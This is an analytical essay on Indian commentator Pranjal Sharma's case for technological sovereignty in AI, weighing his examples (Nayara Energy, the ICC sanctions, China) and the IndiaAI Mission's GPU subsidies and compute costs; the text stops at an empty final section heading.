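# Pranjal Sharma on India's place in global AI development and governance

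## Who Pranjal Sharma is and how his subject moved from adoption to sovereignty

Pranjal Sharma is an Indian economic analyst, newspaper columnist and author who lives in New Delhi and writes about technology, business and globalisation. In *India Innovates: Technological Sovereignty in a Weaponised World* (2026), he argues that India must not depend on foreign powers for technology that they could turn against it, and he counts artificial intelligence among the most important cases. This goal is usually called technological sovereignty, which means a country's ability to use and control the technologies it depends on without another state being able to cut them off.

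He came to this question gradually. His books from 2017 to 2023 covered how companies, many of them Indian, adopt new machines and software, and how this affects jobs and profits. Judging by the extracts and reviews, he wrote little in them about who owned the technology or which government had authority over the owner.

Sharma has spent his career in journalism. According to the World Economic Forum, he has a degree in economics, studied media as a postgraduate at the University of Westminster in London, and spent over thirty years in leading roles in print, television and digital media. In his book review *5IR*, the internet entrepreneur Ajit Balakrishnan (2023) lists Sharma's employers as the Times of India Group, the India Today Group, CNBC Network 18 and Bloomberg UTV. Sharma's publisher, HarperCollins (2023), describes him as a former head of Bloomberg TV in India. He is a contributing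 editor of the magazine Businessworld and has written for the daily Business Standard since at least 2018, where in recent years he has had a column every second Sunday.

He also sat on the World Economic Forum's Global Agenda Council for eight years, and Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, describes him as a regular speaker at the Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. He is a non-resident fellow at ORF Middle East, an offshoot of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, though his page there lists no publications.

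None of these biographies mentions AI research, engineering or a government post. Sharma writes as an economic commentator who knows Indian business well, and his judgments about what AI systems can do deserve the same weight as any well-informed journalist's. The biographies mention that he sits on the boards of enterprises that use emerging technologies but do not name the enterprises, so readers cannot check whether any would gain from the policies he recommends.

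### Three books about adoption

Pan Macmillan India published Sharma's *Kranti Nation: India and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* in September 2017. *Kranti* is Sanskrit for revolution. The "fourth industrial revolution" is World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab's term for the spread of AI, robotics, 3D printing and objects that send data over the internet. In it, Sharma collected more than fifty examples of Indian organisations using these technologies in everything from water pumps to chai shops.

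In *What the Fourth Industrial Revolution means for India*, an extract from the book, Sharma (2017) called this revolution "a leveller" because Indian firms would be using the same technologies as firms in the developed world. He worried about employment, since twelve to thirteen million people were entering the Indian job market every year and he thought automation was better suited to countries with few workers. He recommended retraining, a joint platform for ministries, state governments and industry, and collaboration with the United States, Germany and the European Union. In his 2026 book, he instead describes the US and the EU as powers that can press technology companies into hurting Indian organisations.

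Ahluwalia (2017), reviewing Sharma in *The 4IRs of progress*, argued that the new technologies threatened the very idea of the sovereign nation, and gave bitcoin as an example because no state controls its supply. Ahluwalia added that such questions were not Sharma's concern, since he had set out to chronicle how businesses adapt. In one case Ahluwalia picks out, Google is simply a useful partner to two Indian eye-hospital groups, working with them to detect diabetic retinopathy, a major cause of blindness.

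In *India Automated*, which followed in November 2019, Sharma (2019) supported automation even though almost a million job seekers were joining India's economy each month. He argued that machines could take over dirty, dangerous, difficult or dull work. They also produced data, which he considered a bigger gain for industry than the saving on labour, because a factory with data on its machines' activity can correct a fault before it turns out a batch of bad products. He compared India with the United States on skills, citing a consulting firm's estimate that India had 48,000 to 50,000 professionals with skills in AI and related software and the US had about 52,000. He warned that other countries could quickly train more.

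The book touched on misuse, but Manish (2019), in the mostly favourable review *Decoding Digital India*, still called it uncritical. The passage on facial recognition shows why. Sharma reported that the technology had helped the Delhi police trace 3,000 missing children, granted that it "could have terrible consequences if it goes rogue", and left it to the government to act responsibly. Manish objected that Sharma did not examine how a database of faces could become a tool of surveillance. At this stage, Sharma saw the danger in careless use at home and did not raise foreign suppliers as a risk.

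In *The Next New: Navigating the Fifth Industrial Revolution*, which HarperCollins brought out in May 2023, he widened the view from India to the world. The book rests on interviews with business leaders and on figures from the research firm MarketsandMarkets. Smith, in *The Fifth Industrial Revolution by Pranjal Sharma*, quotes the formula at its centre:

(ESG + Fourth industrial revolution) × SDGs = 5IR

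ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance standards by which investors judge companies, and the SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The formula is shorthand for the claim that companies will now have to put the technologies of the fourth revolution to social and environmental use. Sharma writes that the fifth revolution "is more caring". As Balakrishnan pointed out, there is no agreement on what the fourth industrial revolution consists of, let alone a fifth. Governance becomes one of Sharma's three pillars here, alongside technological breakthroughs and climate goals, but by governance he means ethics, safety and social inclusion.

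### When control became the subject

*India Innovates* has a very different table of contents. Vikas Publishing lists nine chapters, two of which explain what technological sovereignty is and why it matters. The other seven apply it to domestic data, rare earths and computing, navigation and shipping, digital infrastructure, AI, defence, and manufacturing and agriculture. Some of the same firms appear again, but the question is now who can order them to stop.

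His columns help date the shift more precisely. In 2019 Business Standard ran "Modi 2.0 must enhance tech prowess" in May and "Losing the edge in tech competitiveness" in November. According to the summary of the November column, India's better ranking for ease of doing business helped investors in India but did nothing for the ability to compete abroad. Sharma was already thinking about the nation, but his fear was that it would fall behind, not that someone could switch off its systems. In September 2020 Business Standard ran a column on private cloud, which gives a firm control over the server that holds its data and over the server's location. This is his later theme of sovereignty, applied to a company instead of a country.

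A talk Sharma gave in March 2022 marks a halfway point between adoption and sovereignty. According to a summary by its host, the analysis service Monthly Barometer, the pursuit of technological and economic independence now determines Indian foreign policy, and "walled gardens" are replacing the open trade of the 1990s, which had mostly served the West. Because the wording is the host's, the summary is safer evidence of Sharma's topics than of his phrasing. Business Standard's summary of "India has begun to create its own tech", from April 2023, is about satellite start-ups and investment in farm technology, although the title could suit a column on sovereignty.

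By the autumn of 2024, Sharma had written in *India's needs more supercomputers* that computing power was as crucial to a nation's "economic sovereignty" as telecom and digital infrastructure. Business Standard's list of titles shows that he followed this with columns on biotechnology as a weapon, technology as a national priority and rare earth magnets between January and August 2025.

Sharma reused material from those 2025 columns in an undated essay for The Sunday Guardian. He must have written it before the new book appeared, because his byline still credits him with *The Next New*. The essay covers magnets, undersea cables, the technology ministry's budget and the risks of biotechnology. All four had been subjects of columns that year, and some details match closely, such as the forecast that new cables would quadruple India's capacity to transmit data. An argument about dependence opens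 the essay and connects the four subjects. Its first examples are the international payment system Swift, which cut off Russia, and Microsoft, which suddenly stopped its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company. Much of that opening reappears almost word for word in the published excerpt from *India Innovates*. The case for sovereignty therefore seems to have taken shape in 2025, partly from material he had first gathered as a reporter on technology and industry.

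Sharma's move from adoption to sovereignty matched a wider shift in India. Waghre (2025), in *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty*, attributed the sharper Indian debate that year to disputes with Washington over trade, tariffs, Russian oil and the American role in the conflict between India and Pakistan. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a national move from "digital adoption" to "digital swaraj", *swaraj* being the independence movement's word for self-rule. Nothing in the dates suggests that Sharma was far ahead of this shift.

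Sharma also continued to write about adoption. Business Standard lists twenty of his columns from March to 22 November 2026. Three are clearly about national control: one in June on China's self-reliance, one in July on how national concerns are reshaping AI, and one in November on a remote feature inside chips that threatens sovereignty. Most of the others could have appeared in 2019, with topics like smart bearings, pumps for a nuclear reactor, AI cameras and tools for small-town sellers.

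### Models, chips and foreign law

The AI technology that a foreign power might withhold is usually a foundation model or the machinery behind it. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are one type. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions improve. This is very expensive, so most businesses build on a model that someone else has trained.

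Many developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers query them over the internet, so they can turn away a customer or a whole country. Other developers publish a model's internal numbers, known as weights, for anyone to download. A bank in Pune that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides, if the bank has the machines, though it may have to wait for someone else to produce a better version.

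The machines provide compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which, like training a model, requires many simple calculations at the same time. According to The Pioneer's *The grid, the chip and the future of AI*, advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips running without a break, and the "cloud" depends on land, cooling systems and high-voltage cables. In *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy*, Kumar names compute as one of four pillars of AI, with algorithms, data and talent, and calls GPUs its standard measure. The measure is rough, since a new GPU can do several times the work of an old one, but governments still use it. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, has counted its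 computing targets in GPUs.

A country cannot secure sovereignty just by requiring data centres within its borders. A data centre in Mumbai is subject to Indian law, but if an American company runs it, that company must also obey American law. A foreign government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or, usually through sanctions, to stop serving a customer. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within American jurisdiction must produce data in its control when it receives a valid order, even if the server is abroad.

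Sharma is mainly interested in companies cutting off services. In *India can't rely on global tech giants for its digital systems*, the excerpt from his 2026 book, he writes that the big technology companies are mostly under the legal jurisdiction of North American and European governments. He gives the case of Nayara, which lost services from Microsoft and the German software company SAP, though Microsoft later restored its own. He also cites International Criminal Court judges who lost their Gmail and Amazon accounts and the use of their credit cards after Washington blacklisted them. These cases show that companies do cut off customers for political reasons, but they involve office software, email and payments, and in neither did a country lose an AI model.

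According to Balakrishnan's review of *India Innovates*, Sharma reports that foreign companies control almost all the data centres operating in India, especially the very large ones. If he is right, India's exposure is wide. Data localisation, which requires certain data to stay in the country where it arises, gives only partial protection. It makes the data easier for Indian regulators to reach, but the operator still has a parent company abroad. Specialists have not settled how much Indian control would be enough. According to Prokerala's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India*, a roundtable in New Delhi in December 2026 discussed whether a foreign-provided service can count as sovereign if India controls how it runs.

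### Where his views are on record

Most of Sharma's journalism is behind Business Standard's paywall, which limits what anyone can safely attribute to him. The best evidence is what he has published openly under his own name, which includes the excerpt from *India Innovates* in ThePrint, the Sunday Guardian essay, the first paragraphs of a few columns, and the extracts from the two early books on the World Economic Forum's site. These texts are short and general on AI policy. They show that he wants India to have its own AI capabilities and why, but they do not set out a programme.

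Two substantial reviews cover the rest of *India Innovates*. Balakrishnan's is warm and appeared in the newspaper that prints Sharma's column. Suri (2026), in *Why India cannot afford to lose technological sovereignty*, is more critical and quotes Sharma's definition of technological sovereignty, which the published excerpt does not include. Both reviews are good evidence of the book's topics and examples, but weaker evidence of Sharma's own views, because a reviewer's inference can easily be mistaken for the author's opinion. For instance, Suri writes that Sharma "implicitly endorses" the Chinese approach to technology, a reading Sharma may or may not accept.

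Titles and summaries are reliable for dates and topics but little else, especially since newspaper editors often write them. The summary of the July 2026 column includes the phrase "a subtle balance between local control and innovation", but that isn't enough to tell which side Sharma leans to. The endorsements on the publisher's page need similar care because they give other people's views. In one, Arvind Gupta of the Digital India Foundation says that India should shape global rules on AI.

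## Sharma's case for technological sovereignty and the objections to it

In *India Innovates*, Sharma argues that national security includes secure finance, food, health care and energy as well as an army, and that all of these now run on technology. Companies and government offices in nearly every sector depend on digital platforms. The owners of the largest platforms have big development centres in India but answer to foreign governments, which have begun to use their power over these companies as a sanction. Sharma concludes that dependence on the platforms is a security risk and that India must build up its own technology.

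This conclusion is too broad. Sharma first says that India should avoid relying too heavily on technologies that are "strategic or can be weaponized", which suggests a limited set. A few lines later, he writes that governments can weaponise every technological service that an international company offers. If so, his test excludes nothing and does not help India decide what to build first. He also moves from what governments could do to what India should prepare for without estimating how likely a cut-off is in any given field.

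Sharma's oldest example is military. According to Balakrishnan, the book describes how India discovered during the 1999 Kargil War that it could not use mapping technology it had licensed, and so set out to develop its own satellite navigation system. This example strongly supports sovereignty, because the technology mattered in wartime and India was able to build a replacement. Sharma's recent examples are commercial and support his argument less well.

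### What happened to Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, and it has more than 6,000 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of the company. On 18 July 2025, the European Union included Nayara in its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia. Sharma writes that Microsoft and SAP cut Nayara off "because it buys oil from Russia". The trade journal WorldECR (2025) instead gives Rosneft's stake as the EU's main reason. The difference affects how far the case applies to other companies, since several Indian refiners bought Russian oil but only Nayara had Rosneft as a part-owner.

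Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* (Outlook Business) reported that employees lost their Outlook email and Teams messaging, and that Nayara complained it could no longer reach its own data. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law gave Microsoft a reason to suspend the services. Microsoft restored them on 30 July, two days after the court issued notice and just before the hearing. In a statement quoted in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about "service continuity" for Nayara.

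The dispute with SAP has lasted far longer. Nayara uses SAP's software for accounts, purchasing, plant maintenance, staff and tax. According to its court petition, which Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP* summarises, it had spent 18 years fitting the software to its operations. SAP left the software running but withdrew support, including security patches, expert help, the portal for downloading updates, and the keys Nayara's programmers needed to modify the code. When India changed its goods and services tax that September, Nayara told the court it could not issue invoices because SAP had blocked the module for the new rules, Outlook Business reported.

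The court initially refused urgent relief. On 21 September 2026, it ordered SAP India to resume support for Nayara Energy immediately and restore the situation that existed before 24 July 2025, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). SAP had argued that its German parent risked criminal liability under EU sanctions. The judge replied that SAP India was an Indian company and that the contract gave Indian law priority over foreign rules. The order is interim, and it is unclear whether SAP has complied.

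Sharma's book came out before the ruling, and the excerpt does not discuss what Indian courts can do. The courts gave Nayara some help. The case against Microsoft ended within days, but the order against SAP took almost fourteen months, and a court in Delhi has little power over the German parent company that controls the software.

An Indian email service could have spared Nayara the first week of trouble only if the company had signed up before the sanctions. After Microsoft cut it off, Nayara turned to the Mumbai company Rediff, which could let employees email each other again but could not recover old messages from Microsoft's cloud. Nayara needed its own backups to recover those, and a company can make backups without a national technology programme. An Indian rival to SAP would have helped only if Nayara had adopted it years earlier. In its petition, Nayara said it could not switch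 to any alternative.

The refinery cut operations because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing. Saudi Aramco and Iraq's state oil marketer SOMO also stopped selling crude to Nayara, according to Offshore Technology. Indian software could not have solved these problems, though Indian ships, storage tanks and banks could have eased some of them. By late September 2025, the company was recovering with government support and working with State Bank of India on payments in local currency, according to Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025).

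This somewhat supports the broad scope of Sharma's book, which has a chapter covering shipping and describes efforts to revive Indian shipbuilding. It lends less support to the excerpt, where he presents Nayara purely as a lesson about technology companies.

### Swift and the judges in The Hague

Sharma's description of Swift as a payment system that "switched off services to Russia" is too broad. Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. In 2022, the EU ordered it to disconnect only certain Russian banks. Sharma's main point still holds, because Swift obeyed the law where it is headquartered and Russian customers lost the service.

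His account of the International Criminal Court is more accurate. By December 2025, the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's staff, including six judges, for pursuing investigations into American and Israeli officials. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost access to her credit cards, Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. In *Life under sanctions*, the Slovenian judge Beti Hohler says that without cards it is "sometimes impossible" to make a reservation or buy a plane ticket. Sharma writes that the judges could not book travel at all through platforms linked to American banks. He also mentions closed Gmail accounts, whereas the Associated Press reports that Microsoft cancelled the chief prosecutor's court email address.

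Such cut-offs are hard to predict, according to the same report, because businesses and individuals that give "financial, material, or technological support" to a sanctioned person risk heavy fines and prison, so many stop dealing with that person altogether. Nayara likewise complained that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the EU's rules. Sharma describes governments putting pressure on companies, but a company worried about penalties may cut off a customer without any official asking it to. This makes the risk wider than he suggests and harder for Indian diplomats to negotiate away.

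The US government has since gone further. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced new measures on 9 October and promised to continue a campaign to dismantle the court. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the measures are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 and could cripple the court's work. An attack on a whole institution is closer to what Sharma fears for India than the troubles of nine people. However, an American company would lose far more business by abandoning India than by abandoning the court.

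### What he takes from China and the United States

Sharma expects AI to divide along national lines. In *Technology as a national priority*, Sharma (2025) says that people had attributed the biases of Western models to missing information and weak training. He concludes from errors in the model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek that AI platforms "will be as biased as their makers want them to be". He thinks models largely reflect the outlook of the society that produces them, and predicts that the "fragmentation and polarization" of language models will accelerate in 2025 as every government seeks control over its own.

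Sharma conflates two causes of bias here. A developer may deliberately train a model to avoid a subject, or the model may pick up a slant from its training text unintentionally. DeepSeek's errors could at most be evidence of deliberate bias in one Chinese model. They don't show whether American developers want the errors their own models make. An Indian developer could avoid deliberate bias, but its model could still reproduce a foreign outlook if it were trained mainly on foreign text.

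The column offers a reason for building Indian models that is separate from sanctions, which is that foreign models carry the outlook they acquired in training. DeepSeek publishes its weights, which protects Indian users from a cut-off, but a downloaded copy keeps that outlook unless someone retrains it. Greater political interest in control would not by itself prove the prediction that the market will fragment, because governments could all want national models while their citizens keep using American and Chinese ones.

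In the book, Sharma contrasts China's controlled market with India's open one. According to Balakrishnan, he describes the Great Firewall, the filtering system that blocks platforms such as Facebook in China, and Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign suppliers in ten strategic sectors. Behind the firewall, companies such as Tencent and Baidu came to dominate the home market and kept its data in the country. Suri quotes Sharma as calling the result a "semi-autarkic yet innovative digital economy" (autarky is a country's ability to do without foreign trade).

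Sharma argues that India does almost nothing to ring-fence its data. The main exception is a Reserve Bank of India rule that data on Indian users of UPI, the national instant payment system, must stay in India. He also describes efforts to have Indian cloud companies store government data. He warns of "data colonisation", in which a few companies mine human life as a resource and control the rules of the digital world.

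Data localisation would not stop this, because it does not limit what a company may do with the data, and an Indian company could exploit the data as thoroughly as a foreign one. Sharma makes a similar slip in the excerpt by moving from the market power of the big technology companies, which American regulators are fighting in court, to the foreign laws that those companies obey. Indian ownership would address the problem of foreign laws but could leave the market power unchanged.

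China also depended on foreigners more than the word "semi-autarkic" suggests. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire*, a chapter from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, traces much of China's rise to foreign technology and investment. In 2004, for example, the Chinese railway ministry arranged joint ventures with train makers such as Siemens and Alstom, offering them a huge market in return for manufacturing know-how. Chinese engineers absorbed and improved the technology, and the state-run company CRRC now competes with its former partners around the world. China still relies on foreign companies for advanced chips, the equipment to make them and chip design software.

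Sharma may accept much of this. According to Suri, he describes a Chinese system that controls foreign links on China's terms without blocking them. In that case, the lesson for India is to bargain harder with foreign companies, not to shut them out. India would be bargaining in less favourable conditions than China, which acquired much of its know-how before Western companies and governments saw it as a threat.

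### Access, control and ownership

Suri quotes Sharma's definition of technological sovereignty as a nation's ability "to access, control and weaponize critical technologies without necessarily owning them". "Weaponize" is a surprising word in a book that warns against weaponised technology. Read literally, the definition means a country is fully sovereign only if it can do to others what the EU did to Nayara. The excerpt, by contrast, is defensive and mentions only the need to avoid over-reliance.

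The phrase "without necessarily owning them" is also in tension with Sharma's claim that India will need strong capabilities "in every field". The two are compatible if capability means having people who can run, repair and, if necessary, replace a technology, whoever owns the rights to it. An Indian team running a downloaded foreign model on machines it controls would then qualify. Yet Sharma measures progress by a stricter standard than this loose definition, since most of the examples in the excerpt are of domestic production, including telecom hardware, power equipment, drug ingredients, satellites and drones. That standard is closer to self-sufficiency, which India's World's *Tech Atmashakti, Not Tech Atmanirbharta* treats as just one of four meanings of technological sovereignty.

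The strength of Sharma's case depends largely on what he means by control. Nayara had paid for its licences, dealt with an Indian subsidiary and signed a contract under Indian law, and it still lost SAP's support. Owning a machine may not guarantee control either. Sharma's November 2026 column on chips concerns this kind of risk, though the remote feature that worries him is unclear from Business Standard's summary. American lawmakers have discussed putting controls on advanced chips to keep China from obtaining them. Depending on their design, such controls could restrict hardware that an Indian company had already bought and installed.

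A customer can gain some control without ownership by arranging for someone else to take over in an emergency. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that SAP has promised to keep Microsoft's services running for European government clients of its Delos Cloud, even if a foreign government tries to cut them off. SAP made this promise four months after it stopped supporting Nayara. An Indian operator with the skill and the legal right to run foreign software could offer similar protection in India. This would fit Sharma's definition well, though he does not propose it in the excerpt.

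### Should India specialise?

Suri accepts that technological sovereignty matters but doubts that India needs to build everything. He points to Taiwan and the Netherlands, which he thinks have a high level of autonomy because the whole world needs what they specialize in. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A country in this position can threaten to retaliate if another state cuts it off, and can concentrate its money and engineers on a few things it does better than anyone else.

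Recent events offer some evidence that this works. In 2025, the Trump administration froze export controls aimed at China after tightening them. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, published in India's World, cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who suggest that China's own controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, prompted the change. But China has many other sources of power, so a smaller country with one strong niche might not do as well.

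Sharma would presumably answer that focusing on a niche leaves everything else exposed. A world-class Indian chip industry would not have restored Nayara's employees' email, although it might have made Brussels more cautious. But his definition partly supports Suri. To be able to "weaponize" critical technologies, a nation needs something that others cannot easily buy elsewhere, and it is more likely to develop that by concentrating its effort than by spreading it over every field.

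Suri also wanted Sharma to judge whether India has its priorities and spending right, and whether its current efforts will succeed. Balakrishnan's friendlier review suggests that Suri has a point. It describes Sharma praising the technology funds in the 2026 budget, and it mentions the second phase of the national semiconductor programme and new language models from the start-up Sarvam AI. These announcements and early products show that India is trying, but they are little help in judging which programmes deserve more money or which ones India should drop.

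Suri's last complaint is that Sharma pays too little attention to resistance from the countries that own the leading technology, which Suri says will not want another competitor after their experience with China. Suri cites the historian Dwaipayan Banerjee on India's earlier attempt to build a computer industry. According to Princeton University Press's summary of Banerjee's *Computing in the Age of Decolonization* (2026), some of the difficulties came from Cold War politics and American corporate monopolies, but India's own technocratic elite was also to blame because it preferred profitable technical services to costly research and manufacturing. Sharma sees foreign governments as a threat to India's use of technology, but he says much less about how they, or Indian businesses with easier ways to make money, might obstruct India's efforts to build its own.

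### Collaboration instead of autarky

Lokendra Sharma and Ashwin Prasad share Pranjal Sharma's distrust of Washington but draw a different conclusion. In the article *In the face of Washington’s tech shenanigans*, they discuss the AI diffusion framework, export rules that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The framework put India in a second tier of countries, which faced quotas and licences for advanced AI technology. The Trump administration scrapped it, but the two expect similar controls to return in other forms.

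This is better evidence for Sharma's case about AI than anything in his excerpt, because a government planned to restrict India's access to AI technology as general policy, and no Russian shareholder was involved.

Lokendra Sharma and Prasad nevertheless want India to "double down on international tech collaboration" while it still can, and to use that collaboration to develop its own strengths. *Heads you win, tails I lose* makes a similar case from history. Western-led export controls restricted India's access to nuclear and space technology for decades. India withstood them partly because it had built basic capabilities through early work with Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and France. The essay also recommends open technologies, which are harder for any one government to withhold, and suggests India could work with Europe on an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software many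 AI developers use to program its chips.

Pranjal Sharma warns against being "over-reliant" on other countries, but his definition of technological sovereignty explicitly allows for technology that India does not own, so he is not arguing for complete autarky. He could also reply that foreign partnerships create the dependence he worries about, since 18 years with SAP left Nayara unable to switch. But Nayara was a customer, whereas India's nuclear and space scientists used foreign partnerships to learn to build things themselves. The test is whether Indian engineers could carry on after the partner left. Joint projects can be designed with this in mind, and even a purely domestic project can fail the test if it depends on imported parts.

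*Heads you win, tails I lose* raises another problem for strategies that put domestic production first. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, it argues that Britain and later the United States rose to power by spreading important technologies through their economies better than their rivals did. If the same is true of AI, a foreign model that thousands of Indian factories and hospitals use well could strengthen India more than an Indian model that few people adopt. Sharma's first three books were largely about the spread of technology, but in the excerpt from *India Innovates* he does not explain how India should choose between producing AI and spreading its use when it cannot afford both.

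## Computing power and Indian AI models

In his September 2024 column on supercomputers, Sharma writes that connectivity and computing power are "as important as highways and factories" for an economy. According to a line under the headline, which an editor may have written, the technology has to be affordable and accessible for private firms and the government. The comparison with highways implies a role for the state, since few companies build their own roads. It doesn't indicate how much computing power India needs or what Indians should use it for.

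The column opens with Param 8000, India's first home-built supercomputer, and the new Param Rudra machines, then turns to a government plan for 10,000 GPUs. *India's Emerging Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a paper from PIB, the government's press office, describes Param Rudra as built with Indian-designed hardware and software. The GPU plan matters more for AI and relies on imported chips.

In February 2025, Sharma linked India's "national technology programmes" to governments' wish to control their own language models, and mentioned a geospatial mission and a possible fund for deep-technology start-ups. He sounded approving but did not argue for any particular programme. In March 2026 he wrote a column on AI in Indian languages. According to Balakrishnan's review, *India Innovates* describes two language models from the start-up Sarvam AI as a possible turning point, though some of that enthusiasm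 may be the reviewer's. Sarvam had help from the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for Indian developers.

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The cabinet gave the IndiaAI Mission Rs 10,371.92 crore and a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The budget is about Rs 104 billion, or $1.2 billion, over five years.

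Most of the GPUs belong to private companies. The government invites them to bid, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets its hourly price. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for time through an online portal, and the IndiaAI Mission pays part of their bill. There are 14 successful bidders, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Their chips come from foreign suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google. India's technology ministry, MeitY, acknowledges in *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". An export ban could therefore stop the pool from growing, although chips already in Indian data centres would probably keep working.

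MeitY puts the pool at more than 38,000 GPUs. Some may not be running yet, since PIB wrote in June 2026 that a facility of this size "is being established". Earlier, Outlook Business reported that companies had committed about 34,333 GPUs but installed only about 17,374. Bakshi writes in *India's ecosystem strategy in the global AI race* that the government announced another 20,000 at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. By October, the government was running a bidding round for 10,000.

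Outlook Business described a "supply crunch", but in October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government therefore plans to let suppliers sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. It will also buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the new round and pass it on to Indian users as they apply. In terms of Sharma's highway comparison, India is building capacity ahead of demand, which can be sensible, but GPUs lose value much faster than roads.

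Developers of foundation models go through a separate selection process. MeitY asked for proposals in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and received 67, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. By July 2026 the government had chosen 20 for support, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Accounts conflict on how much of the developers' compute costs the government covers. A source quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* said that developers get all their compute free, while other users get 40% off. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) instead mentions support for "up to 25% of compute costs" through grants and equity. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is set to receive a small stake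 in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute.

Most of the subsidy goes to developers of foundation models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals up to October 2026. These developers received about 83% of the Rs 1,275 crore committed, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. Some researchers were awarded only Rs 18.

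Overall spending has been slow. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the Mission spent Rs 19 crore in its first financial year. The government then cut the second year's budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for the third. Even if the Mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year allocation after three years.

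### What a training run costs

An Indian company that trained a model on 2,000 GPUs for 30 days would use 1.44 million GPU-hours (2,000 × 30 × 24). Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, gives the subsidised price as about Rs 65 per GPU-hour, so the training would cost about Rs 9.4 crore.

However, Rs 65 is probably too low for the best chips. Business Standard reports that the lowest bids averaged about Rs 115 an hour, which a 40% subsidy reduces to Rs 69. For Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, the lowest bid was about Rs 140, or Rs 84 after the subsidy. PIB says only that the subsidised rates are under Rs 100, compared with more than Rs 200 worldwide.

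Vajiram & Ravi's *India to Develop Its Own Large Language Model* lists the price abroad as $2.50 to $3 an hour. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports a similar range from MeitY. The last row of the table uses an exchange rate of Rs 86 to the dollar and is only a rough guide, because both figures date from 2025 and rental prices change quickly.

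| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reported subsidised price | Rs 65 | Rs 9.4 crore |
| Lowest H100 bid, less 40% | Rs 84 | Rs 12.1 crore |
| Lowest H100 bid, no subsidy | Rs 140 | Rs 20.2 crore |
| Price abroad, 2025 | $2.50–3 | $3.6–4.3 million (Rs 31–37 crore) |

On these figures, a company using H100s saves roughly two-thirds, and more of the saving comes from the low bids than from the subsidy. But the companies most likely to need 2,000 GPUs for a month are the selected developers, who may pay nothing, so the discount matters more to smaller users.

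Cheap computing time is also less useful if users cannot rely on it. A cloud consultant told Singh that leases last no more than seven days, which is risky even for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. If the same limit applied to the 30-day run, the company would need five leases in a row. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer. He added that many of the available GPUs are better suited to running finished models (inference) than to training leading ones.

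Subbarao also thinks India has too few researchers who can design new kinds of models and too little text in Indian languages to train them on. The Mission does little about the shortage of text, because nearly half of its budget goes to compute and only a small part to datasets.

Sahdev (2026) goes further in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, arguing that competition will make compute cheaper whether or not India pays for it, so public money should go to data, which nobody else will collect for India. This is a good argument if India can always buy chips. Sharma's case for sovereignty rests on the fear that it can't. That fear gives India a reason to buy chips early, even at a worse price, but less reason to leave them idle.

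### What India has built so far

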